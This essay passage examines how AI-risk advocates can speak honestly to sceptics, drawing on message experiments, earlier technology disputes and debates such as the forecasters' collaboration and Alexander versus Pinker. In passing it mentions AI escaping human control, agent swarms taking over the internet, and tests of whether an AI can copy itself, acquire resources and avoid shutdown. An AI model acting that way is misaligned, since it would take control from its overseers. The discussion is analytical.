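Conservatives may also hear these messages differently now. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) reports that in September President Trump called the danger an "AI Hoax" spread by the radical left. None of the Engagious participants had heard him say so. But Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, released in October, in which between 54% and 60% of Republicans in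 each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules, helped run the poll, and it is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen. Even so, many Republican voters hadn't adopted the president's view.

It isn't clear whether the conservatives in July disliked the executives or disliked being asked to take anyone's word. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which American voters read anonymous quotations about AI from Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, Trump's adviser David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. They agreed most with the Pope's, followed by Hawley's. Since the voters didn't know who was speaking, they must have preferred what the two men said. A similar test could show conservatives Amodei's warning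 with and without his name.

### An evening at Harvard

All these messages were short. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened when an audience spent about an hour on the subject. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and others. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

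About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who filled in a survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would make humanity extinct or permanently and severely disempower it if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

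How much people's views shifted depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
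| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate counterarguments such as the one about human writing. But only two of the ten experts changed their views at all, so the group's fall may mean nothing. The lack of any upward movement is more interesting because it matches the experience of advocates who found machine-learning researchers hard to persuade, though these experts may simply have heard Soares's arguments before. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people whose views had just changed may have felt they hadn't known much beforehand.

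The people in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. Their average estimate before it began was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a very similar question, so they were very different from a room full of sceptics. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left unimpressed. The study had no comparison group that spent the hour on something else. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, as both of the paper's authors had been on the stage.

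Still, some listeners at Harvard heard the full claim, stated bluntly and challenged at length, without becoming less worried. AI Impacts' participants mostly became less worried after seeing counterarguments that nobody answered. At Harvard, Soares could answer each counterargument on the spot, and most of the listeners who changed their views became more worried. O'Keefe's results would lead us to expect this difference, but the two audiences had so little in common that the comparison is weak evidence.

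### The comparison nobody has made

These studies measured different things, so findings that look contradictory can both be right. Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose which theme would get them to act, and extinction messages came last. Hoes and Gilardi measured how dangerous people thought AI was, and found that extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe. Similarly, the Engagious groups could support a testing rule without fearing catastrophe, while people in Hou and colleagues' study could come to think worse of AI and trust tests less.

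None of the tests covers the choice an advocate faces when a sceptic says AI is just hype. Hardly any singled out sceptics, and no speaker granted for the sake of argument that AI is hype, with or without adding that she didn't believe it. None of the tests measured what listeners thought the speaker believed, so even the best can't show whether a message misled anybody.

A cheap test with only three versions of the argument would show some of this, but a thorough experiment would begin by finding sceptics. Researchers could survey a large group some weeks beforehand, select those who think AI risk is negligible, far off or a distraction, and record their reasons. Asking early would make people less likely to guess what the later part was about. The researchers would then randomly assign each sceptic to one of six texts, five of which make the same case for requiring companies to test their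 systems.

| Version | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | An article about something other than AI |
| Plain | The case for the rule, with no mention of hype |
| Concession | The same case, opening with "even if AI is hype" |
| Disclaimer | The concession, plus "and I don't think it is" |
| Disclaimer and estimate | The disclaimer, plus the speaker's estimate of the chance of catastrophe |
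| Full view first | The estimate and her reasons for it, followed by the case for the rule |

Comparing the concession with the disclaimer would answer the main question, so those two texts should differ by a single clause. The next version, which adds the estimate, would show how much the disclaimer alone leaves out. The researchers should use several wordings and several speakers who believe the estimates they give. Otherwise the result might depend on one unlucky sentence, as the mental health score did.

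The researchers would measure support for the rule, worry about AI, participants' guesses at the speaker's estimate, trust in the speaker, and support for something stricter, such as a pause. Ashkinaze and colleagues used sliders from 0 to 100 in their second experiment to leave people room to become more supportive. That would be useful here too, because the Engagious groups already liked such rules. Participants should be free to stop reading without losing their payment, so that the researchers can see whether the blunter versions drive sceptics away.

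The researchers should first tell a random half of each group what the speaker really thinks, then ask everyone again about trust and about the rule. That would separate the effect of learning the speaker's views from the effect of answering twice. The other half should learn the truth at the end, since some of them will have read a text likely to mislead them. A survey a month later would show whether any effects last.

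The experiment needs a large sample because the effects are probably small. The typical correlation in O'Keefe's research, 0.10, corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers need about 400 people in each group. Showing that a disclaimer barely reduces support for the rule is harder than detecting a reduction. If the disclaimer makes no difference, ruling out a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,240 people in each of the two groups being compared. With 400 in each of the other four groups, the whole experiment would need about 4,100 sceptics, fewer than half the number of people Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

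If the disclaimer made people's guesses more accurate and support for the rule held up, an advocate would have no good reason to leave it out. If support fell, she would know how much she lost by being honest, and whether she lost more among people who think AI is hype than among those who think it is a distraction. The researchers could also reverse the experiment, with frightened listeners and a speaker who thinks extinction is a fantasy.

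## Earlier technology disputes in which advocates softened or overstated a warning

Nobody has yet run an experiment like that, but advocates in earlier technology disputes faced similar choices. American climate campaigners decided to talk about jobs instead of climate change. Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology, tried to draw attention away from a disaster scenario he had described. Carl Sagan told television viewers to expect failed harvests that never came, and a group of geneticists paused their research over a danger that turned out to be very small or absent. People have since blamed or praised these advocates for what followed, often on thin evidence.

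### Climate change without the words

In March 2009 the White House met environmental groups to discuss how to win a climate law. President Obama's advisers worried less about opponents who denied that people were warming the planet than about voters who had other priorities. According to DeSmog's *What Happened to Obama's 'Planet in Peril' Rhetoric?* (2015), the public wanted to hear about jobs and security during the financial crisis, and had begun to associate climate action with higher unemployment. Common Dreams (2012) quotes a Guardian reporter's finding that the White House studied polls and focus groups, then chose to present climate change as a chance to create jobs rather than as an urgent environmental problem.

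Betsy Taylor, a strategist who attended the meeting, said most of the groups agreed that they could talk about clean energy jobs but not climate change. In her account, relayed in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is David Axelrod Responsible for Climate Change Inaction?*, the campaigner Bill McKibben stood up and told everyone this was a mistake that would come back to haunt them.

The campaigners accepted the public's priorities but not the claim that climate change was unreal or harmless, and they still talked about it. After one White House meeting, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) spoke of "oil addiction" but still called for climate legislation. In December, NRDC (2009), another large environmental group, said the issue was about jobs and national security, but also mentioned cutting carbon pollution. Listeners could easily have learned what these groups wanted but would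 have heard less about their reasons.

President Obama's own language moved further away from climate change. Roll Call, quoted in Common Dreams (2012), noted that his 2009 Earth Day proclamation was an urgent call to address global warming, while the 2012 proclamation didn't contain the word "climate". He also left the subject out of his State of the Union address in January 2011. Revkin (2011), in *Obama Ducks and Covers on Climate*, accepted building an energy policy on points of agreement but objected to avoiding the climate entirely. The White House had promoted clean energy as a source of jobs, but clean energy then became a political burden. That September, Obama sent Congress a jobs package with no clean energy in it, as Lehmann and Rahim (2011) reported in *Obama Skips Clean Energy to Avoid a Political Battle on Jobs*.

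The House of Representatives passed a climate bill in June 2009, but the Senate never did. The campaigners had adopted their silence three months before the House vote, so it may not explain the bill's failure. In Current Affairs' *We Now Know the Full Extent of Obama’s Disastrous Apathy* (2023), McKibben himself offers another explanation, that the administration thought it had only enough political capital for health care. If so, the quiet language partly reflected how little the White House was willing to risk for the climate, and franker campaigners might not have changed that.

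### Whether silence left denial unanswered

Advocates who stop discussing the climate also stop answering people who deny that it is changing, and American newspapers had given those people plenty of space. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied a random sample of 636 news stories about global warming from four leading newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether people were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Another 41% emphasised the human contribution or mentioned nothing else, and 6% emphasised the doubts. In every year from 1990 on, the coverage differed significantly from the scientific consensus, as defined mainly by the reports of the UN's climate panel.

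Boykoff and Boykoff found false balance in newspaper coverage of climate change, because scientists largely agreed that people were contributing to it. But they measured what newspapers printed, not what readers believed. A blogger objected in *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) that surveys had repeatedly found Americans accepting the scientific consensus, and that the study mishandled the relationship between science and policy. The second objection has some force too. Boykoff and Boykoff also compared coverage of what governments should do with a supposed consensus on immediate, mandatory action, but a person can accept all the climate science and still doubt mandatory limits.

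These stories all appeared years before the White House meeting, so they can't show what effect the silence had. If most voters still accepted the science in 2009, campaigners had less denial to answer than their critics feared. But campaigners still needed to persuade voters that the climate mattered more than other issues, and talking about jobs wouldn't do that.

### The same argument in 2025 and 2026

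After losing the 2024 election, Democrats again argued about how to talk about climate change. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank close to the party, advised them in the title of a report not to say "climate change". According to Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?*, its researchers had found that voters in swing states overwhelmingly agreed that climate change was a problem but didn't treat it as a priority. The institute wanted Democrats to win on other issues and address climate change once in power.

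Climate Power's *Cost of Living Messaging* (2025) similarly told local officials to talk about climate and clean energy in terms of household costs, citing the 78% of Americans who were worried about the cost of living. Becker (2025), in *Democrats Are Starting to Get It On Energy Costs*, argues that moral appeals to fight climate change don't influence the voters Democrats need to persuade.

Democrats in Congress seem to have listened. Mentions of climate change in their press releases have fallen sharply since 2025, according to a count described in Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced 'Climate Hushing'*. They also seem reluctant to mention clean energy. Some of this may only be because they have so many other quarrels with President Trump. But Kahn's *What Trump's victory taught Democrats about climate change* (2025) reports that some Democrats have changed the policies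 they promote as well as their language. Advocates who soften their language as a tactic should worry that the policies they promote may change too, though these politicians may have lost interest in the policies before they changed their language.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island leads the opposition to this advice within the party. He thinks climate change is already a cost-of-living issue because it is raising insurance premiums, and he compares leaving fossil fuel companies out of the story to telling Little Red Riding Hood without the wolf. In a post that Medill on the Hill quotes, he also argued that voters lose enthusiasm when their leaders stop talking about an issue.

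The polls don't clearly support either side. *The Earth is sizzling, but ‘climate hushing’ is hot right now* (Riccardi, McDermott and Willingham, 2026) cites an April survey in which about 6 in 10 Democrats called climate change a very big problem, roughly the same as in 2016. The silence hadn't visibly reduced their concern, contrary to what Whitehouse might expect, though it could still have reduced their enthusiasm. Another survey that month found that 58% of registered voters would prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming. That suggests candidates lose little by mentioning it, but people can prefer such a candidate and still vote on the price of petrol.

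Both sides also cite elections. Searchlight's chief of staff, Danielle Deiseroth, points out that Zohran Mamdani ran for mayor of New York on affordability and didn't mention climate change in his advertisements. Michelle Deatrick, who chairs the party's climate council, answers that Democrats won seats on Georgia's utility regulator by combining affordability with renewable energy and the climate. Since all these candidates talked about affordability, their victories don't show whether mentioning the climate won or lost votes.

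The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, suggests telling voters that clean energy will make electricity cheaper. Someone who believes this can say it without misleading anyone about the policy. Searchlight's plan is for politicians to win on other subjects and then act on the climate, which is riskier because voters may feel they never agreed to it. Searchlight has at least published the plan, so opponents can warn voters beforehand.

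### Grey goo

Drexler introduced the term nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) for the use of tiny machines to build products atom by atom. He feared that the public would be too excited by the possible benefits, such as curing cancer, to think about the dangers, so he described a worst case, which he called "grey goo", in which the machines copied themselves out of control. Some scientists thought such machines were impossible, and the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued this in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003.

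In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that machines that can't copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called the old runaway-replicator scenario an "obsolete distraction", but maintained that physical law didn't forbid it. He also didn't accept Smalley's claim that the whole project was impossible.

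Drexler's revision looks mostly sincere. He wrote that researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces a factory that Phoenix designed in 2003 to earlier designs by Drexler and Merkle, so the engineering ideas were older than the announcement. But Drexler also had a tactical reason to publicise the change, because he believed that other scientists were denying his ideas partly to keep their own fields from being associated with grey goo. The institute he had founded announced the paper under the headline *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), which was plainly meant to reassure. Having a tactical reason does not make the revision insincere, and his main criticism of himself was that he should have begun describing desktop-sized factories sooner.

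Drexler still thought the technology was dangerous, chiefly because of what people might deliberately do with it while competing for money and power, but many readers will have missed this. Treder (2004), in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, announced the same paper for the centre where Phoenix worked, and said that fear of runaway machines was drawing attention away from more serious risks of the technology. But the Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology pioneer slays ‘grey goo’ myths* (2004) said the paper "admits" that self-replicating machines aren't needed, and the University of Toronto Magazine reported that Drexler had dismissed the grey goo scenario as a myth. An Australian newspaper quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and two sentences later as warning about nanotechnological weapons.

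Drexler believes that the fuss over grey goo polarised people and held back research, but his own account is the main evidence for this, and blaming the nickname is more comfortable for him than blaming his idea. He would have preferred to call the scenario "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He thought, probably correctly, that this name would have attracted less attention, but in 1986 he wanted people to pay attention to the dangers.

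An AI safety advocate may have to make a similar correction. If she no longer believes in a route to catastrophe she once described, she should say so, and say in the same sentence what still worries her. Otherwise people may report that she has stopped worrying about AI.

### Nuclear winter and the Kuwait oil fires

In the early 1980s, some members of the Reagan administration thought the United States could win a nuclear war, or at least survive one. Carl Sagan, an astronomer with a popular television series, answered them in October 1983 in Parade, a Sunday supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. He and four colleagues published the research in *Science* about two months later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. They had calculated that dust and smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet by an average of 15 to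 25°C, and wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. They acknowledged their model's limitations in the paper, but in public Sagan concentrated on its most extreme predictions.

Fred Singer, a physicist who opposed Carl Sagan over nuclear winter, wrote for the Independent Institute that the theory worked only if the smoke was exactly the right thickness, covered the whole earth and stayed up for months. Singer was a partisan in the dispute and called the theory politics disguised as science. But he could also name critics more sympathetic to Sagan, such as the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who expected a nuclear war to cool the earth, though by much less than Sagan's group had calculated.

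In January 1991, as Kuwait's first oil wells burned during the Gulf War, Sagan forecast on the television programme *Nightline* that the smoke's effects would resemble those of the 1815 eruption of the volcano Tambora, which led to failed harvests and hunger in North America and western Europe. He said this seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the northern hemisphere (quoted in Zimmer, 1992, *Discover*).

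It got much colder under the smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the Asian monsoon arrived as usual. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (Dallas Morning News, 1992) cites research that found the smoke neither warmed nor cooled the globe. The smoke would have had to rise seven or eight miles to cause a nuclear winter, but it never got above three or four. Sagan's colleagues had assumed that black smoke would absorb sunlight, warm up and climb. The real smoke was paler than they expected and mixed with water, which probably washed it out of the air faster. Firefighters also put out the last well in November, although some early estimates had said the work would take three years.

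Sagan later admitted in one of his books that his prediction had been wrong. American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) reproduces the passage. Singer, who had argued against him on *Nightline*, was also wrong, though closer. He expected the smoke to stop rising at about 3,000 feet and rain out within five days.

The failed forecast did little to refute nuclear winter, since the oil fires produced less than 1% of the smoke that a full nuclear war would, but it did show researchers that they needed to revise some of their figures. Richard Turco, one of Sagan's co-authors, blamed television, where a scientist has two minutes and all the qualifications drop out. But Sagan could have added in a few seconds that other scientists expected the smoke to have little effect outside the Gulf. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires*, many meteorologists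 found the gloomiest predictions close to preposterous.

It is harder to say what good or harm his style did. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, mentioned him to Reagan in 1988 as a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons. But the two countries had many other reasons to cut their arsenals, and Gorbachev may have praised an American to Reagan just to be diplomatic. In 1984 physicists who supported Reagan's planned missile defences set up the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to "balance" criticism of those defences with favourable views. Its members later did the same with climate change, on which newspapers were already giving both sides similar space.

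Sagan's exaggerations gave these opponents something to attack, but they would probably have attacked him even if he had been more careful, because even a fairly mild nuclear winter would have been awkward for people who hoped to fight a nuclear war from behind a missile shield. Such attacks can also make other scientists too cautious. The climate scientist Michael Mann has written that his colleagues often emphasise the best case because these tactics have hurt them.

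### The geneticists who stopped their own work

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford in June 1971 to object to one of his planned experiments. It would have combined bacteria that can live in the human gut with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg held off on the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers to put off experiments that might create toxic, cancer-causing or antibiotic-resistant organisms, and researchers everywhere complied.

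In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the research. The most prominent doubter was James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. He had signed the letter but now wanted to lift the pause with or without safety rules, and complained that the risks couldn't even be measured. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), he and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, warned that regulating such risks could bring the police into the laboratory.

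The organisers granted that nobody could measure the risks but didn't accept this as a reason to ignore them. They recommended four levels of precaution, with the strictest for the experiments that looked most dangerous, and wanted the rules to loosen or tighten as researchers learned more. They deliberately left out the ethics of engineering people, partly for lack of time and partly because it seemed too speculative.

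The public took up the wider questions anyway. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts the hearings that Cambridge, Massachusetts, held in 1976 on Harvard's plan for a new genetics laboratory. The mayor, Al Vellucci, suggested that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The council imposed a three-month halt and set up a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. After hearing more than 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended rules that largely matched the federal guidelines, and Cambridge adopted them. The city's residents had been much more frightened than the scientists at the start, but they came to agree with them about the rules.

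Congress alarmed the scientists more. Its members had introduced 16 bills on the subject by 1978, and one proposal included prison sentences for breaking the guidelines. In 1977 Berg called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous", but when a television interviewer asked whether he regretted his warning, he wouldn't say what he would do if he had to decide again. Watson was more willing to criticize the pause. He called it a silly emotional response and titled one of his attacks on it *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly* (1978).

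The bills failed, and federal officials relaxed the guidelines from 1978 and made them voluntary three years later. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, accept that the people who saw no risk were right, because scientists had by then done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer still think being frank helped. In their view, the public discussion built support for measured rules that officials could later relax, and Congress never passed a restrictive law.

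They were judging their own conduct, and nobody knows what Congress would have done if the scientists had kept quiet. Watson could argue that without the letter there would have been no bills to defeat. David Baltimore, who also signed it, thinks things would have been much worse without it. Some of Watson's regret also depends on hindsight. In 1974 neither he nor Berg had the results of all those experiments, and a warning can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist.

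### Why these cases don't establish a rule

These disputes support conflicting lessons. Climate campaigners were right about the danger, but they softened their language and failed to get a law through the Senate, which seems to favour candour. Sagan overstated his case and lost credibility, which seems to favour caution. The geneticists got sensible rules after raising an alarm about something harmless. So even an advocate who knew which style had worked best would not know whether it had given people an accurate view of the danger.

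The four disputes are also famous partly because they became fights. If scientists had quietly warned officials about another technology and the officials had fixed the problem, few people would now write about it, and a mild warning that went unheard would leave little to study. A fair test would need a list of all such warnings, including the forgotten ones, and some way of guessing how each would have turned out with different wording.

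Four cases would be too few to show that candour works better, even if they all favoured it. If wording made no difference and each dispute were equally likely to favour candour or count against it, all four would still favour it one time in sixteen.

People working on AI risk already use some of these precedents. Katja Grace wrote a long case study of Asilomar for an AI safety institute, and a communications specialist has proposed an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies audiences and shares its advice. The proposal mostly avoids the problems above because it relies on new research about what people think of AI rather than on lessons from 2009.

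### How AI differs

Clean energy reduces carbon emissions whether people build it to save money or because they fear floods. Climate campaigners could therefore talk about jobs and still get what they wanted, as long as clean energy remained part of the plan. Retraining schemes and age limits on chatbots, by contrast, would do nothing to stop an AI escaping human control.

Climate change also differs from AI in how far experts agree. Most climate scientists agreed that humans contribute to warming, so Democrats who avoid the subject are leaving out something well established. An advocate who speaks frankly about extinction from AI cannot cite a similar consensus. The politics of the two issues may be growing more alike, however, since President Trump has now called both climate change and the danger of AI a hoax.

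Drexler could drop his warning about grey goo because he thought nobody would have a reason to build it. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build more capable agents, so advocates can't give up their main fear on the same grounds. A sceptic might reply that advocates, like Drexler, have described one kind of machine when engineers will find another kind easier to build. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue something similar when they predict that companies will build AI that people can supervise.

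The geneticists had an easier task in several ways. Most of them worked in universities, and the government funded much of their research, so it could attach rules to the money. They all observed the pause of 1974, whereas no leading AI company joined the one that campaigners called for in 2023. The geneticists could also test their fears gradually. Each harmless experiment was some evidence of safety, because a dangerous microbe would probably have been dangerous in the first laboratories that made it. If AI becomes dangerous only when it is much more capable, years of safe use will be weaker evidence that later systems are safe.

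Sagan's mistake is the easiest one for an AI safety advocate to repeat. Nobody could test nuclear winter directly, so he tied it to a smaller event that viewers could watch, and that event did not turn out as he had warned. Dario Amodei's warning of September 2026, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, runs the same risk. Amodei said only that it could happen, but Sagan also hedged, and few people remember that. If the internet is still working normally in late 2027, sceptics will reasonably count that against Amodei's timing, and some will treat it as a refutation of AI risk as a whole. An advocate who gives a date can say in advance what she would conclude if the event has not happened by then.

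## What happened when AI safety advocates engaged sceptics or adopted their language

Hindsight can easily distort accounts of the older disputes, partly because hardly anyone recorded what people believed before and after they heard a warning. AI safety advocates and sceptics have left better records of some of their encounters.

### A debate with two votes

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked an audience in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it doesn't.

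Like Bengio, LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, so the advocates could start from that shared premise and ask what would keep such machines under control. He answered that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would build in goals and guardrails to keep the machines obedient. Mitchell doubted that superhuman machines were close, and thought that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. The advocates therefore had to answer the two sceptics differently in front of the same audience.

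Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion. Munk Debates (2023) reports that 3% changed their opinions, which would leave about 64% in favour, though some accounts put the shift at four points. The series declares the side that gains votes the winner, so the sceptics won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

A shift of three points is also a net figure. If 13% of the audience had switched to the sceptics and 10% to the advocates, the totals would have changed by the same amount. The advocates had twice as many supporters to lose. Some people may have changed their vote without changing their estimate of the risk, since someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity could vote either way, depending on what he takes "poses a threat" to mean.

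### Forecasters who argued for weeks

An evening may be too short to change anyone's mind about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer attempt. The institute studies how to make forecasts more accurate, and in a tournament it ran in the summer of 2022, experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about dangers to humanity. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why.

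The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, and their median was 0.12%. Participants put in 25 to 100 hours each, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

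Each group of forecasters could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement. This is some evidence against Mikhail Samin's advice to assume that a listener is missing some fact or inference. Conspiracy believers changed their minds far more after a few minutes with a chatbot than these forecasters did in weeks, probably because the chatbot could point to established facts, while the forecasters were arguing about what would happen over the rest of the century.

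The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the disagreement between concerned participants and sceptics to expectations about how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Concerned participants also gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. Such a sceptic may therefore agree with each step of an advocate's argument and still distrust the argument as a whole.

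The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a demonstration would move them more than theory had. The concerned group would worry less if nobody found such an AI by 2030, because years of progress would have passed without producing one. But on average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

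One incident is unlikely to do much more. To raise his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if one is coming as if it isn't. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of real event these sceptics said they cared about, but it is surely not such strong evidence, because tests can be badly secured even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

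The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. An advocate talking to one of these sceptics could sincerely agree with him about the long run and then discuss timing. She shouldn't tell him that he already accepts her view of extinction, because the question also covered other disasters.

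With only 22 participants, the study can't show how sceptics in general respond to long discussions. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed, so their views may have been unusually settled. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, refers in its subtitle to the limits of this kind of collaboration. Unlike the Toronto debate, the discussions produced questions that both sides thought were worth checking.

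### An essay that both sides signed

*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written jointly by the two teams in November 2025, lists what they all believed about the next few years instead of trying to convert either team. It says at the start where their longer forecasts differed.

The most useful thing the *AI 2027* group did with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor was to state their agreement conditionally. They distinguished existing AI from "strong AGI", a much more capable kind. The *AI 2027* group agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Each side could keep its own forecast, and readers could see exactly which premise the two sides disputed.

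Each side conceded points its opponents could use. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They also accepted that it would be bad if AI rapidly improved itself in secret inside one company, and that governments should watch for this. The *AI 2027* group accepted that AI may keep failing at mundane tasks, that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Both sides supported transparency, audits and reporting, and wanted governments to be able to follow what the industry is doing.

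This is the argument from shared premises at its best, because everyone sincerely held the premises and said where they disagreed. But it probably worked so well because each group had already published its full view. If an unknown advocate told a sceptic that AI is a normal technology for now, she would have to explain what she expects afterwards, or he would assume she agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor.

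The essay also went no further than the two sides agreed. They agreed about reporting and audits. The AI Futures Project went on to call for a pause as soon as possible, but the points of agreement don't commit Narayanan and Kapoor to that.

### Alexander and Pinker

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, took a very different tone with Steven Pinker. On 20 September 2026 he wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people like him paranoid and preposterous, and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought debates before a voting audience reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated subject to two sides, and that bets should be about predictions people can check rather than who sways the crowd. The Toronto vote suggests his objections had some merit.

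Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's integrity. He didn't take back calling most doom scenarios "preposterous", and said that an attack on an idea isn't an attack on a person. But Alexander had also accused him of making or promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, and that nobody should trust them because of their unconventional lives. If the accusation is accurate, Pinker's distinction doesn't cover those claims, because they are about people.

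Pinker conceded some points too. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 relaying a report by The Decoder, he admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. An advocate could argue for a fair amount of policy from those premises without prefacing them with "even if".

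In his reply, Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding the truth had never been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and would have enjoyed reading it back to him on stage. He promised to answer Pinker's four arguments before attacking his honour.

One of those arguments was that people who fear AI wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can increase without limit. On this view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that a later model will at some point be more intelligent than people in the same ordinary sense. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark.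 He also mentioned a 2017 joke paper which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has several dimensions. People can disagree about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but they agree that a cruise ship is bigger than both.

Alexander also argued from Pinker's own premises. Pinker has written in defence of *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. Someone who accepts *g* in people can't dismiss the idea of general intelligence as confused. Alexander believes in *g* too, so he misled nobody by using it, and he added that Pinker needn't accept his wider theory, only that the models keep improving. This argument seems to answer the complaint about a single quantity, but it answers the one about experiment less well, because a very intelligent machine might still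 have to wait months for drug trial results.

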